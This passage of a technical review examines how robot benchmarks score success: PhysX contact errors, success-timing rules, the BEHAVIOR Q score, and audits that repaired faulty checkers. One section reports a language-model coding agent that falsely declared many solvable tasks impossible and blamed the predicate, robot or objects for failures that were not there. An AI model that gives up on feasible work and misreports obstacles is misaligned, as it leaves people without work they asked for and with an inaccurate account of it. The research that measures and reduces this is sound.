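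One percentage point matters when policies score close to 100 per cent, though it would hardly matter if they scored 60. The new training method raised the policy's average over all four LIBERO task sets by only 1.3 points, from 97.7 to 99.0, and errors in the environment can be as large as the improvement a paper reports.

### When the physics engine throws the object out

A checker can also compute a relation correctly from a state caused by a simulator error. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which a robot places a can in a basket and lets go. Within one simulation step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot isn't touching it. The can flies out, so the checker correctly reports that it isn't in the basket and records a failure, even though the robot had put it there.

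Zhou and colleagues traced the cause to PhysX, RoboTwin 2.0's physics engine. PhysX detects overlap between objects by computing distances between small pieces of their surfaces. The version in RoboTwin treats any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as if it had no area. Pieces of a thin basket wall can fall below that limit, and PhysX then sometimes reports that the can is deep in the wall when the two aren't touching. In the task with the can and basket, the median false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removes the whole overlap in a single 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

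To measure the effect of contact errors, the researchers recorded every physics step and flagged objects that suddenly moved faster than gravity or the robot could have moved them. On five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers, the LingBot-VA policy failed 44 of 260 episodes, and 40 of those failures contained such an error. On RoboTwin's other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained one.

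A contact error in a failed episode may not have caused the failure, so Zhou and colleagues replayed the same robot actions while limiting how fast PhysX could push the object away. Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes. Contact errors had also produced some successes, because a can thrown into the air sometimes lands back in the basket. In the replay, 10 of the 19 successful episodes with a contact error failed. The policy's success rate on the five tasks rose only from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent, because the false failures and false successes partly cancelled out.

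The better remedy is to repair the engine. With a much lower limit on triangle size, as in a later version of PhysX, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 before, and none contained a contact error. Its results on 39 other tasks barely changed. A second policy, HyVLA, succeeded in 90 episodes in the original engine, one more than LingBot-VA, and 94 in the repaired one, four fewer, though both gaps are small enough to be chance.

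The engine's fault also affects which start states RoboTwin uses, because the benchmark skips those where its scripted expert fails, and the fault affects the expert too. Of 22 start states skipped for this reason in the can task, 16 contained an ejection.

LIBERO and RoboCasa use a different engine, MuJoCo, which treats contacts as slightly soft and removes overlaps between objects over many steps. Zhou and colleagues found contact errors in only 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes, none of them fast. But their method detects sudden motion, so it would probably miss a bowl that sticks to a ramekin.

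They found a different fault in LIBERO's stored start states. In 650 of 2,000, an object begins partly inside the floor or the table, by up to 37.7 millimetres, and MuJoCo pushes it out before the policy acts. The overlap seems harmless, since a policy succeeded in 96.2 per cent of the episodes that began this way and in 94.8 per cent of the rest.

The reliability of the flags depends on the benchmark. For the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flags they checked were real errors. The finding about thin-walled containers in RoboTwin is therefore well supported, but anyone who runs the detector elsewhere needs a person to check the clips.

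### Mistaken claims that a predicate is impossible

Predicates have many real faults, so a robot's repeated failures can be wrongly blamed on them. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that blamed the predicate for its failures. The agent, built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B, wrote robot programs for LIBERO-PRO tasks. For each task, it developed its programs on 15 start states, with feedback on which attempts had failed, and the researchers then tested the final program on 50 new start states.

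In one run through the tasks, the agent gave up on putting the ketchup in the basket because it concluded that the test of the bottle's resting pose was too strict to satisfy. It also gave up on placing a bowl on a plate because it believed the predicate required more precise centring than any robot could achieve. Both tasks reached 100 per cent success in another run. Even the original version of the agent solved both on a second pass through the tasks, with the same predicates, robot and language model.

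These were two of many mistakes, and in most of them the agent blamed the robot or the objects. It wrongly declared an average of 19.5 of the 60 tasks impossible per run. Sun and colleagues then gave it a log of what each action had physically done, such as the gripper closing on empty air, and added lessons to its skill library only if the program they came from had worked. The average fell to 8.5.

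A complaint from a robot that has failed is therefore poor evidence that a predicate is faulty. But a high success rate shows only that a predicate can be satisfied, not that it is fair. The improved agent also reached 100 per cent on putting wine on the rack, apparently the same task that Claude Opus 5 failed seven times. The agent could try different positions on the practice start states and learn which ones passed, while Opus 5 was never told whether an attempt had passed. The 22-millimetre band is achievable but still much stricter than the instruction.

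An object that is too wide for a slot may still satisfy a predicate that requires it to be in the slot. One LIBERO-PRO goal requires a 100-millimetre-wide mug to be in a 55-millimetre-wide slot. Sun and colleagues report 96 per cent success on putting a cup in the back of the desk caddy, which seems to be the same task. In the results that Chu and colleagues list for what is probably that task, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 7 of 10 episodes, while Claude Opus 5 never did. A likely explanation is that LIBERO tests only whether the mug's reference point is within the region's box, which can be true while the mug leans into the slot or rests on top of it.

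## When success is recorded and how partial completion is scored

A goal predicate is true or false at every step of an episode, so a benchmark needs a rule for turning that sequence of truth values into a single success or failure. If it also gives credit for unfinished tasks, it needs a measure of how much of the goal the robot achieved. The rule and the measure can each change which robot scores higher, even if the formula and the grounding are correct.

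### A stack that stands for 0.6 seconds

Let g(t) be 1 if the goal is true at step t and 0 if it is false, and let T be the last step of the episode. A benchmark can record a success in any of these cases:

- any step: g(t) = 1 for at least one t
- last step: g(T) = 1
- set period: g(t) = 1 for k steps in a row

Suppose a robot has 20 seconds to put a red block on a blue one, and the simulator tests the goal 30 times a second. After 8 seconds the robot lets go of the red block and the goal becomes true. But the block is off-centre, so it tips over, landing on the table at 8.6 seconds and staying there. The goal was true for 18 steps, so the any-step rule gives a success and the last-step rule a failure. If the goal must hold for a set period, the episode fails when that period is one second (k = 30) and succeeds when it is half a second (k = 15).

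The first row below is this episode. The other two show that a set period can also go wrong:

| When the stack stands | Intended? | Any step | Last step | One second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 8.0 to 8.6 seconds, then it topples | No | Success | Failure | Failure |
| From 8.0 to 19.0 seconds, then the robot's arm knocks it over | No | Success | Failure | Success |
| From 19.5 seconds to the end | Yes | Success | Success | Failure |

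Only the last-step rule gets all three right, though the third stack might have toppled just after the time limit.

The any-step rule, which records success if the goal is true at any step, is least reliable when an object only passes through an acceptable state. A robot putting a cup on a table almost always touches the cup to the table before opening the gripper. If the test for "on" ignores the gripper, the benchmark records success before the robot lets go. The robot would usually have let go without trouble, so the recorded result is usually right, but the benchmark has not tested the release.

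The any-step rule also makes it more likely that a grounding error will cause an unfinished episode to pass. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition on BEHAVIOR-1K tasks, the average time limit is about 530 seconds, or 15,800 steps. Suppose that in an unfinished episode the simulator wrongly evaluates the goal as true on one step in 100,000, independently of the other steps. The last-step rule would then wrongly pass one unfinished episode in 100,000, and the any-step rule about one in seven. Real errors come in clusters, so the any-step rate would be lower than this, but still higher than the last-step rate.

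The weakness of the last-step rule is that someone has to decide when the episode ends. If only the time limit can end it, a robot that finishes early has to leave its work undisturbed until then. The set-period rule avoids this, but a relation close to its threshold can switch between true and false, and a single step where it is false restarts the count.

### Which rule each benchmark uses

BEHAVIOR uses the any-step rule. Its documentation of the success condition (*predicate_goal*) says that an episode ends as soon as all the goal predicates are true. The evaluator for the 2025 challenge (*eval*) counts an episode as a success if it ended this way. Before each episode, the evaluator runs 25 physics steps while holding the task's objects still so that nothing is wobbling at the start, but it doesn't do this before counting a success.

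ALFRED uses the last-step rule and gives the policy a Stop action, so the robot has to recognise that it has finished. LIBERO seems to use the any-step rule. Jing and colleagues describe LIBERO episodes that ran until the time limit because the simulator failed to register that the task was finished, which implies that registering success ends the episode. PARTNR lets the task's author choose the rule for each condition, and only conditions listed in a terminal constraint must still be true at the end.

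Developers can take advantage of an episode that stops at the first success. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), which describes the policy that won the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, reports that camera images from the start and end of a task can be nearly identical, for instance when the robot lifts a radio and when it puts the radio back. A policy that confuses the two could restart a task it had just finished. For the next challenge, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) removed all frames recorded after a demonstrator had completed the task from their training data, as described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. The resulting policy has no examples of leaving a finished task alone, which is harmless if the episode stops at the first success but could hurt its score under ALFRED's rule.

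BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules*, for the 2026 competition, bases partial credit on the predicates that are true when the episode ends. Full success ends the episode immediately, so a robot that gets all 16 items into the gift baskets for a single step scores 1. A robot that gets 15 items in and then tips over a full basket of four in the last minute keeps credit for only 11. If the software that controls the robot exceeds its allotted computing time, the episode scores zero, regardless of what the robot has done.

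### The Q score at the start, midway and at the end

Srivastava and colleagues introduced the Q score because a plain success or failure reveals nothing about an attempt that stops short. The score uses the goal options C₁, C₂ and so on that flattening produces:

Q = maxᵢ (number of true literals in Cᵢ) / |Cᵢ|

For each option, the software computes the share of literals that are currently true. Q is the largest of these shares, so the robot doesn't have to announce which option it is working towards. Q is 1 exactly when the task is done.

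The hors d'oeuvres goal has two valid options of eight literals each, with the two sausages on tray 1 and the two cherries on tray 2, or the reverse. Both trays are empty before the robot moves, so the four literals that require food on a tray are false, but the four that require food to be off a tray are already true. Q therefore starts at 4/8 = 0.5.

Each piece of food appears in two literals of an option, one that puts it on its own tray and one that keeps it off the other. On the right tray it makes both true, on the wrong tray neither, and anywhere else only the second. If r pieces are on the right tray and w on the wrong one, the option has 4 + r − w true literals. The other option swaps right and wrong, so it has 4 − r + w, and the larger of the two gives

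Q = (4 + |r − w|) / 8

This can never be less than 0.5, whatever the robot does. A simple correction would measure progress from the starting value Q₀:

corrected Q = (Q − Q₀) / (1 − Q₀)

| State | Q | Corrected Q |
|---|---|---|
| Start: the trays are empty | 0.5 | 0 |
| One sausage on tray 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Midway: both sausages on tray 1, the cherries still in the refrigerator | 0.75 | 0.5 |
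| All four pieces on tray 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both sausages on tray 1, one cherry on tray 2 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| End: sausages on tray 1, cherries on tray 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth row, the robot has emptied the oven and the refrigerator and carried all the food to a tray, but it scores the same as a robot that never moved. The correction changes the scale, but the two scores remain equal. Neither version gives credit for taking the sausages out of the oven and leaving them on the counter, because no literal mentions the oven.

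The starting value, Q₀, also differs between chores. It is 0 for the gift baskets, since every item starts outside them, and 0.5 for cleaning the pool, where two of the four literals are true at the start. The tray task in the current release has 13 literals, four true at the start, so Q₀ is at least 0.31. An average of Q over many chores therefore reflects both what the robot did and how the goals were written.

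### Whether the challenge evaluator corrects for the start

The 2026 rules define partial success as the fraction of goal predicates satisfied at the end of the episode. They contain no correction for predicates that were already true at the start. Larchenko and colleagues describe the score the same way.

"Predicates" could mean two things, though. If it means the literals of an option, the untouched trays score 0.5. If it means the top-level conditions that the goal joins with "and", the tray goal has two, one for each kind of food. Both are false at the start, so the score would be 0. The pool goal would still start at 0.5, because its four literals are its top-level conditions.

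The results of the 2025 challenge suggest that robots got nothing for standing still. In BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, four of the 18 entries have a Q of exactly 0. Another three have a Q equal to their success rate, 0.014 in the best case, so they earned no partial credit in any failed episode. The challenge had 50 tasks, and a single task that started at 0.5 would have given even a motionless robot an average of 0.01. So either none of the 50 goals had literals that were true at the start, or the software ignored such literals. (A third possibility is that these teams attempted only a few tasks and got zeros for the rest.)

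The same question applies to Srivastava and colleagues' original experiments, in which robots ended training with a Q of 0 on the 12 simplest activities. The formula gives 0 only if every literal in every option is false.

BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025), a log of changes to the first competition, lists a fix to "partial credit assignment during evaluation" on 8 October 2025 but does not describe the fault. The published formula gives credit for an untouched scene, but the reported scores do not necessarily include much of this credit.

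### Slots that were full before the robot moved

*LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) extends LIBERO with factory tasks in which a robot moves parts between conveyor belts, trays and slots. Some slots already hold a part when the episode begins, and this starting state visibly affects the results. The benchmark tests success at the end of a fixed period, so it follows the last-step rule. When the destination moves, the part must also stay in place as its carrier travels on, which rules out some placements that would pass for only a moment.

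Sung and colleagues report two partial scores beside the success rate:

transfer score = parts newly transferred / parts to transfer

slot score = parts correctly in slots / (parts to transfer + parts already there)

Five policies that other researchers had trained on LIBERO each ran for 360 episodes, and none completed a task. Their slot scores still ranged from 11.2 to 12.5 per cent. The average slot score in the starting states is 12.31 per cent, so a robot that did nothing would have scored about as well as the best policy. The transfer score was 0.4 per cent for π0.5 and zero for the other four.

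Four of the five slot scores are below the starting value. Since those four policies transferred nothing, they presumably knocked some of the existing parts out of place. This is a reason to keep literals that are true at the start, since without them a robot could wreck finished work without lowering its score. Two separate scores seem better than one corrected score, because in a single number a displaced part could cancel out a new transfer.

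Results on the same benchmark also show why partial credit is useful. Sung and colleagues ran π0.5 through seven settings of increasing difficulty. Its success rate fell from 97.0 per cent in the first to 2.1 per cent in the sixth, where the task grew from one object to several, and to zero in the seventh. It still transferred 18.1 per cent of the parts in the sixth setting and 11.5 per cent in the seventh. The policy could still move some of the parts, though hardly ever all of them, and the success rate alone does not show this.

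### Scores in the 2025 and 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenges

The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks entries by Q, a score averaged over episodes and tasks. A completed episode scores 1, so if S is the share of episodes that end in full success, failed episodes contribute Q − S to the average, and the average score of a failed episode is (Q − S) / (1 − S).

| Entry | Full success | Q | Share of Q from failed episodes | Average score of a failed episode |
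|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first place, hidden test | 12.4% | 0.260 | 52% | 0.16 |
| 2025, second place, hidden test | 11.4% | 0.251 | 55% | 0.16 |
| 2025, third place, hidden test | 10.8% | 0.159 | 32% | 0.06 |
| 2026, second place, hidden test | 41.2% | 0.615 | 33% | 0.35 |
| 2026, ninth place, public instances | 27.3% | 0.446 | 39% | 0.24 |

The first two columns of numbers for 2025 come from the official leaderboard, and the last two come from simple arithmetic. About half of the winner's score came from tasks it didn't finish.

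The second-place figures for 2026 come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and are for the official hidden test, which had 100 tasks with 20 start states each. The team's robot runs on Cosmos 3, a model that predicts video and actions together. It had scored almost the same in the team's own three rounds of testing, with a Q of 0.613 and a full success rate of 40.9 per cent.

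Larchenko and colleagues report the ninth-place figures from their own runs on the public start states. Such results depend on honest reporting, because the simulator can give different outcomes for the same policy and start state. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), the log for the second competition, forbids teams from repeating an episode and submitting the best attempt. The organisers replace the top entries' public scores with scores from the hidden test.

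The second challenge had twice as many tasks and cut the time limits from 2 to 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration, so the scores of 0.260 and 0.615 aren't directly comparable. A closer comparison is Larchenko and colleagues' policy, which improved from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 50 tasks that both challenges share, despite the shorter limits. Over all 100 tasks, the policy scored 0.392. Their submission scored higher, at 0.446, because they gave 14 tasks to an agent built on the language model GPT-6 Astra. On those tasks the agent's average Q was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the trained policy, although the submission included only part of the agent's results.

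### Whether partial credit ranks robots fairly

The organisers argue that Q is a smoother and more reliable basis for comparison than the success rate, and the 2025 results give them some support. The second and third entries were only three completed episodes apart out of 500 in the hidden test, a gap that chance could easily produce. Their Q scores were 0.251 and 0.159, because the second entry got much further in the tasks that it failed. The success rate excludes this partial progress, which is nearly all there is to compare when most robots fail most tasks.

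But the two measures can produce different rankings. On the public start states, the eventual winner had the highest Q but only the fourth-highest success rate, completing 11.2 per cent of episodes compared with the runner-up's 14.4 per cent. On the hidden test, the top five were in the same order on both measures, so the earlier difference may have been partly luck.

Another oddity in the runner-up's scores is that its success rate fell from 14.4 per cent on the public start states to 11.4 on the hidden ones, while its Q rose from 0.183 to 0.251. The partial credit from its failed episodes more than tripled, whereas it hardly changed for the entries in first and third place. The new start states seem unlikely to explain this. The team and the organisers may have used versions of the evaluator that computed partial credit differently, which would make Q less reliable than the success rate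 in at least this case.

A more basic objection is that Q gives every literal in an option the same weight. In the pool-cleaning chore, a robot that puts the brush on the shelf but leaves the stains makes three of the four literals true, and so does one that scrubs the pool clean but leaves the brush on the floor. Both score 0.75 if the evaluator counts literals without a correction, though only the second robot leaves the pool usable. A robot that runs out of time with the detergent in its gripper and the pool half scrubbed scores 0.25, less than the 0.5 it would have scored for doing nothing.

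Partial credit can also reward progress that is worth nothing until the last step. Srivastava and colleagues trained robots from states saved a few seconds before a human demonstrator had finished. Q was already close to 1 in those states, so they used the success rate instead because Q was "less informative" there. Most of the robots failed even with one second of work left, although Q alone would have made them look nearly perfect.

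When such scores are averaged, a robot that completes half of its tasks and achieves nothing on the rest has a Q of 0.5. It ranks below a robot that completes no tasks but satisfies 60 per cent of the literals in each, which has a Q of 0.6. Most households would prefer the robot that completes half of its tasks, though a researcher looking for a policy to improve might reasonably prefer the other.

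Partial credit therefore seems most useful for diagnosis and for comparing systems that almost never succeed. That described nearly every entry in 2025, but it was less true in 2026, when the second-placed robot finished two in five tasks and the success rate alone could separate the leading entries. Weighting the literals, for example by how long a person needs to make each one true, could make Q fairer. But someone would have to choose the weights for every chore, and they would be another part of the goal that could be wrong.

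## What audits of success checkers found and what repairs changed

People usually find faults such as the reversed moka pots one at a time, by looking closely at a failed episode. Two studies from 2026 searched for them systematically. Song and colleagues had a language model read the code of success checkers, guess where it was wrong and prove each guess in the simulator. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, started from robots whose scores looked too good. Both teams then repaired the faults they found and measured how much the scores changed.

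### How SimAudit finds a wrong verdict

SimAudit, the pipeline that Song and colleagues built, handles one task at a time in four stages:

1. **Read.** A language-model agent receives the instruction, the checker's code and the scripted expert, if the benchmark has one. From the instruction alone, it writes down what must be true of the scene. From the code alone, it writes down what the checker accepts. Keeping the two apart stops the code from influencing how the agent understands the task.
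2. **Guess.** The agent compares the two descriptions and proposes up to four states in which the checker and a person would disagree. For each, it predicts the verdict and names the line of code responsible.
3. **Stage.** The agent writes a short program that brings about the state in the unmodified simulator, with the robot's own motions where possible, and runs the original checker on it.
4. **Review.** A separate model looks at pictures of the scene from several cameras, together with the instruction and the verdict. It never sees the code. The case survives only if the pictures show that the verdict is wrong.

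One RoboTwin 2.0 task is to place an object on a stand. The checker accepts any state in which the object is within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and both grippers have received a command to open. It doesn't test the object's height or whether the object touches the stand. The agent guessed that an object held in the air would pass, so its program made the robot lift a computer mouse over the stand and then sent the command to open. The checker recorded a success on the next physics step, while the mouse was still in the gripper 21 centimetres above the stand.

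A case counts as a defect only if it has clear pictures, a result from the benchmark's original code, and a reachable state. A state is reachable if the robot or the scripted expert can produce it under simulated physics, or if an object settles into it after release. A state where an object hovers because a program put it there doesn't count. Several states that reveal the same flaw in one task count as one defect.

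| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks audited | 142 |
| States proposed | 568 |
| States in which the checker gave the predicted verdict | 183 |
| Distinct defects after review | 61 |
| Tasks with at least one defect | 49 |

Of the 61 defects, 40 are false acceptances and 21 are false rejections. About a third of the tasks have at least one.

The review stage threw out roughly two-thirds of the 183 cases. On RoboTwin 2.0, 91 cases reached review and 31 were counted as defects, so an audit that relied only on the code analysis would have reported nearly three times as many faults. Of the rest, 37 depended on states that no robot could reach, and in 19 the pictures contradicted the agent's claim or showed a reasonable success. In another three, the pictures didn't show the claimed state, and one case repeated a known defect.

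Two people then examined the 61 defects independently and confirmed all of them. They also looked at 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects. They weren't judging blind, since they saw the checker's verdict beside the pictures, but a defect such as a mouse hanging in mid-air is hard to dispute. The whole procedure took 18 minutes and cost 78 cents per task on average, or about $110 for all 142 tasks.

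### Five causes and three different benchmarks

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause:

| Cause | Example | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A bottle counts as shaken although nothing tests for shaking | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Unstated requirement | A figure 8 fails after a half turn that leaves it looking the same | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
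| Proxy signal | A command to open the gripper counts as letting go | 15 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Transient success | Three blocks count as stacked while the stack is toppling | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **All defects** | | 31 | 18 | 12 | 61 |
| False acceptances | | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| False rejections | | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |

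Missing conditions, loose geometry and transient successes always produced false acceptances, and unstated requirements always produced false rejections. Only proxy signals produced both kinds of error, with ten false acceptances and six false rejections.

The success checkers in RoboTwin 2.0 judge the gripper's state by the last value the policy commanded, treating anything above 0.8 as open and anything below 0.2 as closed on an object. This proxy can produce both false positives and false negatives. The commanded value changes before the fingers move, so a checker can record a release while the fingers are still shut. If the policy stops at 0.7, the checker records no success, even when the cup stands on its coaster and the arm has moved away.

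In ten of RoboTwin's defects, the episode ends in success while the robot still holds the object. Song and colleagues continued those ten runs with the gripper commanded open, and the object ended up in the right place every time. These defects are therefore harmless if the robot was about to let go. But a robot that would never have released the object is also scored as successful, and the recorded episodes don't show whether the robot would have let go.

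The checkers in RoboCasa365, a collection of kitchen tasks, err almost entirely by accepting failures as successes. Many of them call the same few helper functions, which test only contact and horizontal distance. Fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander, and an upside-down mug under the spout counts as ready for coffee. The checkers in RoboDojo, a benchmark that pairs simulated tasks with tests on real robots, mostly err by rejecting successes. They often require a particular orientation for an object that looks the same after a half turn, such as a tape measure. The common suspicion that simulated success rates are inflated is therefore correct for RoboCasa365, partly correct for RoboTwin 2.0 and incorrect for RoboDojo.

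Because tasks share code, the 61 defects also come from fewer than 61 separate mistakes. An error in one helper function counts as a defect in every task that calls it, and one edit could repair all of those defects. This risk is even greater in BDDL, since every goal that mentions "inside" depends on the same grounding.

### Three steps to a repaired checker

Song and colleagues repaired the faulty checkers in a fixed order, because each step relies on the one before.

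The first repair made the checker read the forces between the fingers and the object instead of the gripper command. The checker now counts the object as held while the gripper's links press on it, and as released once they stop. With this change, the mouse above the stand fails the check.

Next they matched each checker's conditions to the instruction. They added missing conditions, such as motion for a bottle that the robot should shake, and removed every condition that the instruction didn't mention, such as the requirement that two bottles be at the centre of the table. They left thresholds unchanged unless the threshold itself was the defect.

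Finally, the repaired conditions must hold for one second before a success counts. This is the set-period rule, and it rejects the toppling blocks, which pass the original checker and begin to fall within 60 milliseconds. (A tap on a bell is over much sooner than that, so a condition for such a task has to record that the touch has happened.)

To check that the repairs hadn't made the tasks harder, Song and colleagues reran the scripted experts, and the repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes. The staged states that had exposed the 61 defects serve as a second test. As with the original checkers, accepting expert episodes doesn't rule out errors on other executions. Song and colleagues don't report rerunning SimAudit on the repaired checkers, which would have been the obvious way to look for such errors.

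### What happened to the scores

The defects show what a checker would do in states the agent constructed. To learn how often real policies reach such states, Song and colleagues scored the same recorded episodes with both checkers. They let each episode continue after the original checker recorded a success, so a robot credited slightly too early could still finish properly and keep the credit.

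| Policy | Benchmark | Original | Repaired | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| LingBot-VA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.1% |
| Evo-1 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.2% |
| X-VLA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 64.9% | 61.6% | 4.7% |
| π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| GR00T N1.5, all training data | RoboCasa365 | 41.2% | 38.8% | 2.4% |
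| GR00T N1.5, 30% of the data | RoboCasa365 | 37.7% | 33.8% | 5.4% |
| Rex-M1 | RoboDojo | 35.5% | 40.0% | 4.5% |
| VPP | RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |

Scores change in the direction expected from the defects, falling on RoboCasa365 and rising on RoboDojo. On RoboTwin 2.0 they fall by less than the share of changed verdicts, because some episodes gain credit while others lose it. For π0.5, the repair reversed 10.2 per cent of the recorded successes and 1.6 per cent of the recorded failures. These false acceptances and false rejections make up 4.7 and 0.9 per cent of all episodes, respectively, and account for the drop in the score from 46.2 to 42.3 per cent.

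Results on some individual tasks changed much more than the averages did. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to press a bell. The simulator sometimes reports a contact point between the gripper and the bell when they are up to 2 centimetres apart, and the original checker accepts it. With the repaired checker, π0.5's success rate on this task falls to zero because its gripper stops above the bell without touching it. X-VLA drops from 95 to 20 per cent, while LingBot-VA, which does press the bell, keeps all its successes. In the task of putting a stapler on a mat, the original checker was too strict. It recorded no successes for Evo-1, although the stapler was on the mat in most episodes, because the stapler was a few degrees away from an angle that isn't specified in the instruction.

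Of the 205 verdicts that changed across the five RoboTwin policies, 92 involved presses counted as successes without contact. Another 50 were successes that lasted less than a second, such as a phone that tipped over after the robot put it on its stand. Only one of RoboTwin's 31 defects is of this second kind, so the number of defects with a given cause is a poor guide to how much that cause affects the scores. Almost a third of the defects involve successes recorded with the object still in the gripper, but these don't appear as a group among the changed verdicts, presumably because the policies nearly always let go a moment later.

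The repairs did not change the overall policy rankings on any of the three benchmarks, but they brought the top two policies on RoboDojo close to a tie. Each policy attempted 11 tasks from ten starting layouts, for a total of 110 episodes. The repair raised VPP from 33 successes to 43 and Rex-M1 from 39 to 44, narrowing Rex-M1's lead from six successes to one.

The RoboTwin scores cover all 50 of its tasks. For the other two benchmarks, Song and colleagues re-scored only the tasks in which they had found a defect, 13 in RoboCasa365 and 11 in RoboDojo. VPP's 9.1-point gain therefore applies only to the faulty tasks, and its gain across all of RoboDojo would be smaller.

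### Faster policies that seemed better

Policies built on large neural networks are slow, and several methods speed them up without retraining by skipping or reusing part of the computation. Chen and colleagues came to the problem through work on these methods, comparing π0.5 with three accelerated variants. On their hardware, π0.5 took 314 milliseconds to plan its next actions, and the fastest variant, DP-Cache-Fast, took 123.

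Such a variant only approximates the original, so it shouldn't be better at the task, but on some tasks it scored higher. Chen and colleagues took these gains as a sign that the benchmark might be faulty. They plotted the paths of objects and grippers against the region that the checker accepts. They watched videos only where a plot looked odd, because recording every episode made evaluation 85 per cent slower. When they found a fault, they looked for the same kind in other tasks and benchmarks.

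The search covered LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus, RoboTwin, RoboCasa, RoboDojo and VLABench, a benchmark of longer tasks that require some common sense. (Song and colleagues describe RoboDojo as outside the scope of this study, but one of the bugs is in it.) It turned up 22 bugs:

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, checker and demonstrations disagree | 9 | The instruction is to grab a block, but the checker requires a handover to the other arm |
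| The robot gets the wrong instruction or start state | 6 | The instruction is to turn the stove on, but the checker requires it off |
| Nobody can repeat a run exactly | 7 | A restored scene is judged against target positions from another scene |

The nine disagreements relate most directly to the goal predicate, but a sound predicate can also give a wrong result if the start state is bad. In a RoboCasa task about moving drinkware from one counter to another, the two counter names could refer to the same counter, in which case the goal was already met before the robot moved. Once the benchmark skipped such scenes, π0.5's success rate fell from 20 per cent to zero.

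Besides the bugs, Chen and colleagues list four design limitations, where the code works as intended but gives a misleading comparison. Some checkers ignore how an object reached its target. Fixed distance thresholds can favour one policy over another. Many objects are far too light, including a hammer that weighs 1 gram. The simulator also smooths out jerky commands that would make a real robot shake.

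The study's title comes from a bug in RoboTwin's task of placing a shoe on a mat, where Jing and colleagues had also seen finished attempts counted as failures. The instruction doesn't specify which way the toe should point, but the scripted demonstrations always point it left, and the checker accepted only that direction. The original π0.5 sometimes put the shoe down facing right and failed. After the checker was repaired to accept both directions, the original π0.5's success rate rose from 65 to 74 per cent, while DP-Cache-Fast's rose only from 68 to 69. The original policy therefore went from 3 points behind to 5 points ahead.

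In another RoboTwin task, the robot has to pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. One accelerated policy knocked its bottle off the table without ever grasping it. The bottle rolled into the accepted region, and the checker recorded a success. Chen and colleagues added a condition that the gripper must have been above the bin within the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered it.

| Task | What changed | Original π0.5 | Accelerated variant |
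|---|---|---|---|
| Place shoe | Either toe direction passes | 65% → 74% | DP-Cache-Fast: 68% → 69% |
| Rotate QR code | Height and release no longer matter | 56% → 66% | ProbeFlow: 59% → 60% |
| Bottles in bin | The gripper must have been above the bin | 24% → 24% | DP-Cache-Slow: 28% → 22% |
| Place fan | The fan weighs 600 grams instead of 10 | 40% → 38% | DP-Cache-Fast: 61% → 33% |
| LIBERO-PRO, changed spatial tasks | The robot gets the right instruction | 0.4% → 53.2% | ProbeFlow: 0.6% → 52.2% |

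The original policy moves from behind to ahead in every row, but a 5-point lead on RoboTwin can easily be chance, because the percentages there are all whole numbers, which suggests only about 100 attempts each. The shoe result is stronger evidence that the checker treated the two policies unequally, since the repair restored nine points to one policy and one point to the other.

In the last row, all four policies went from almost never succeeding to succeeding about half the time. That change matters more than the move from last place to first that Chen and colleagues describe, because the gaps between policies are tiny both before and after the repair. LIBERO-PRO's loader had taken the instruction from an old file name instead of the current task file, so the robots were doing the wrong task. This error may also explain part of the earlier finding that trained policies score zero on LIBERO-PRO,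 if those tests used the same loader. It can't explain all of it, because the repair made little difference on the variants that only move the objects.

The fan result concerns physics more than checking. The policies had learned from demonstrations with a fan that weighed 10 grams, so a heavier fan is partly a new task for them. When Chen and colleagues retrained π0.5 with the correct weight, it reached 53 per cent and DP-Cache-Fast reached 45. This comparison is fairer and still favours the original.

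One of the reversals Chen and colleagues found follows almost entirely from the weights they chose for smoothness. They rank the four policies by smoothness in each episode and give a success 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 points, with the most for the smoothest. On a task where the robot scans an object, the original policy has a success rate of 31 per cent and a score of 31.0, so it must have been the smoothest in practically every episode it completed. ProbeFlow succeeds more often, at 36 per cent, but scores only 14.4, which is exactly 0.4 times its success rate, the weight for the least smooth policy. Chen and colleagues penalise jerky commands because the accelerated policies moved 35 to 43 per cent more jerkily than the original on a real robot, although they had looked slightly smoother in simulation.

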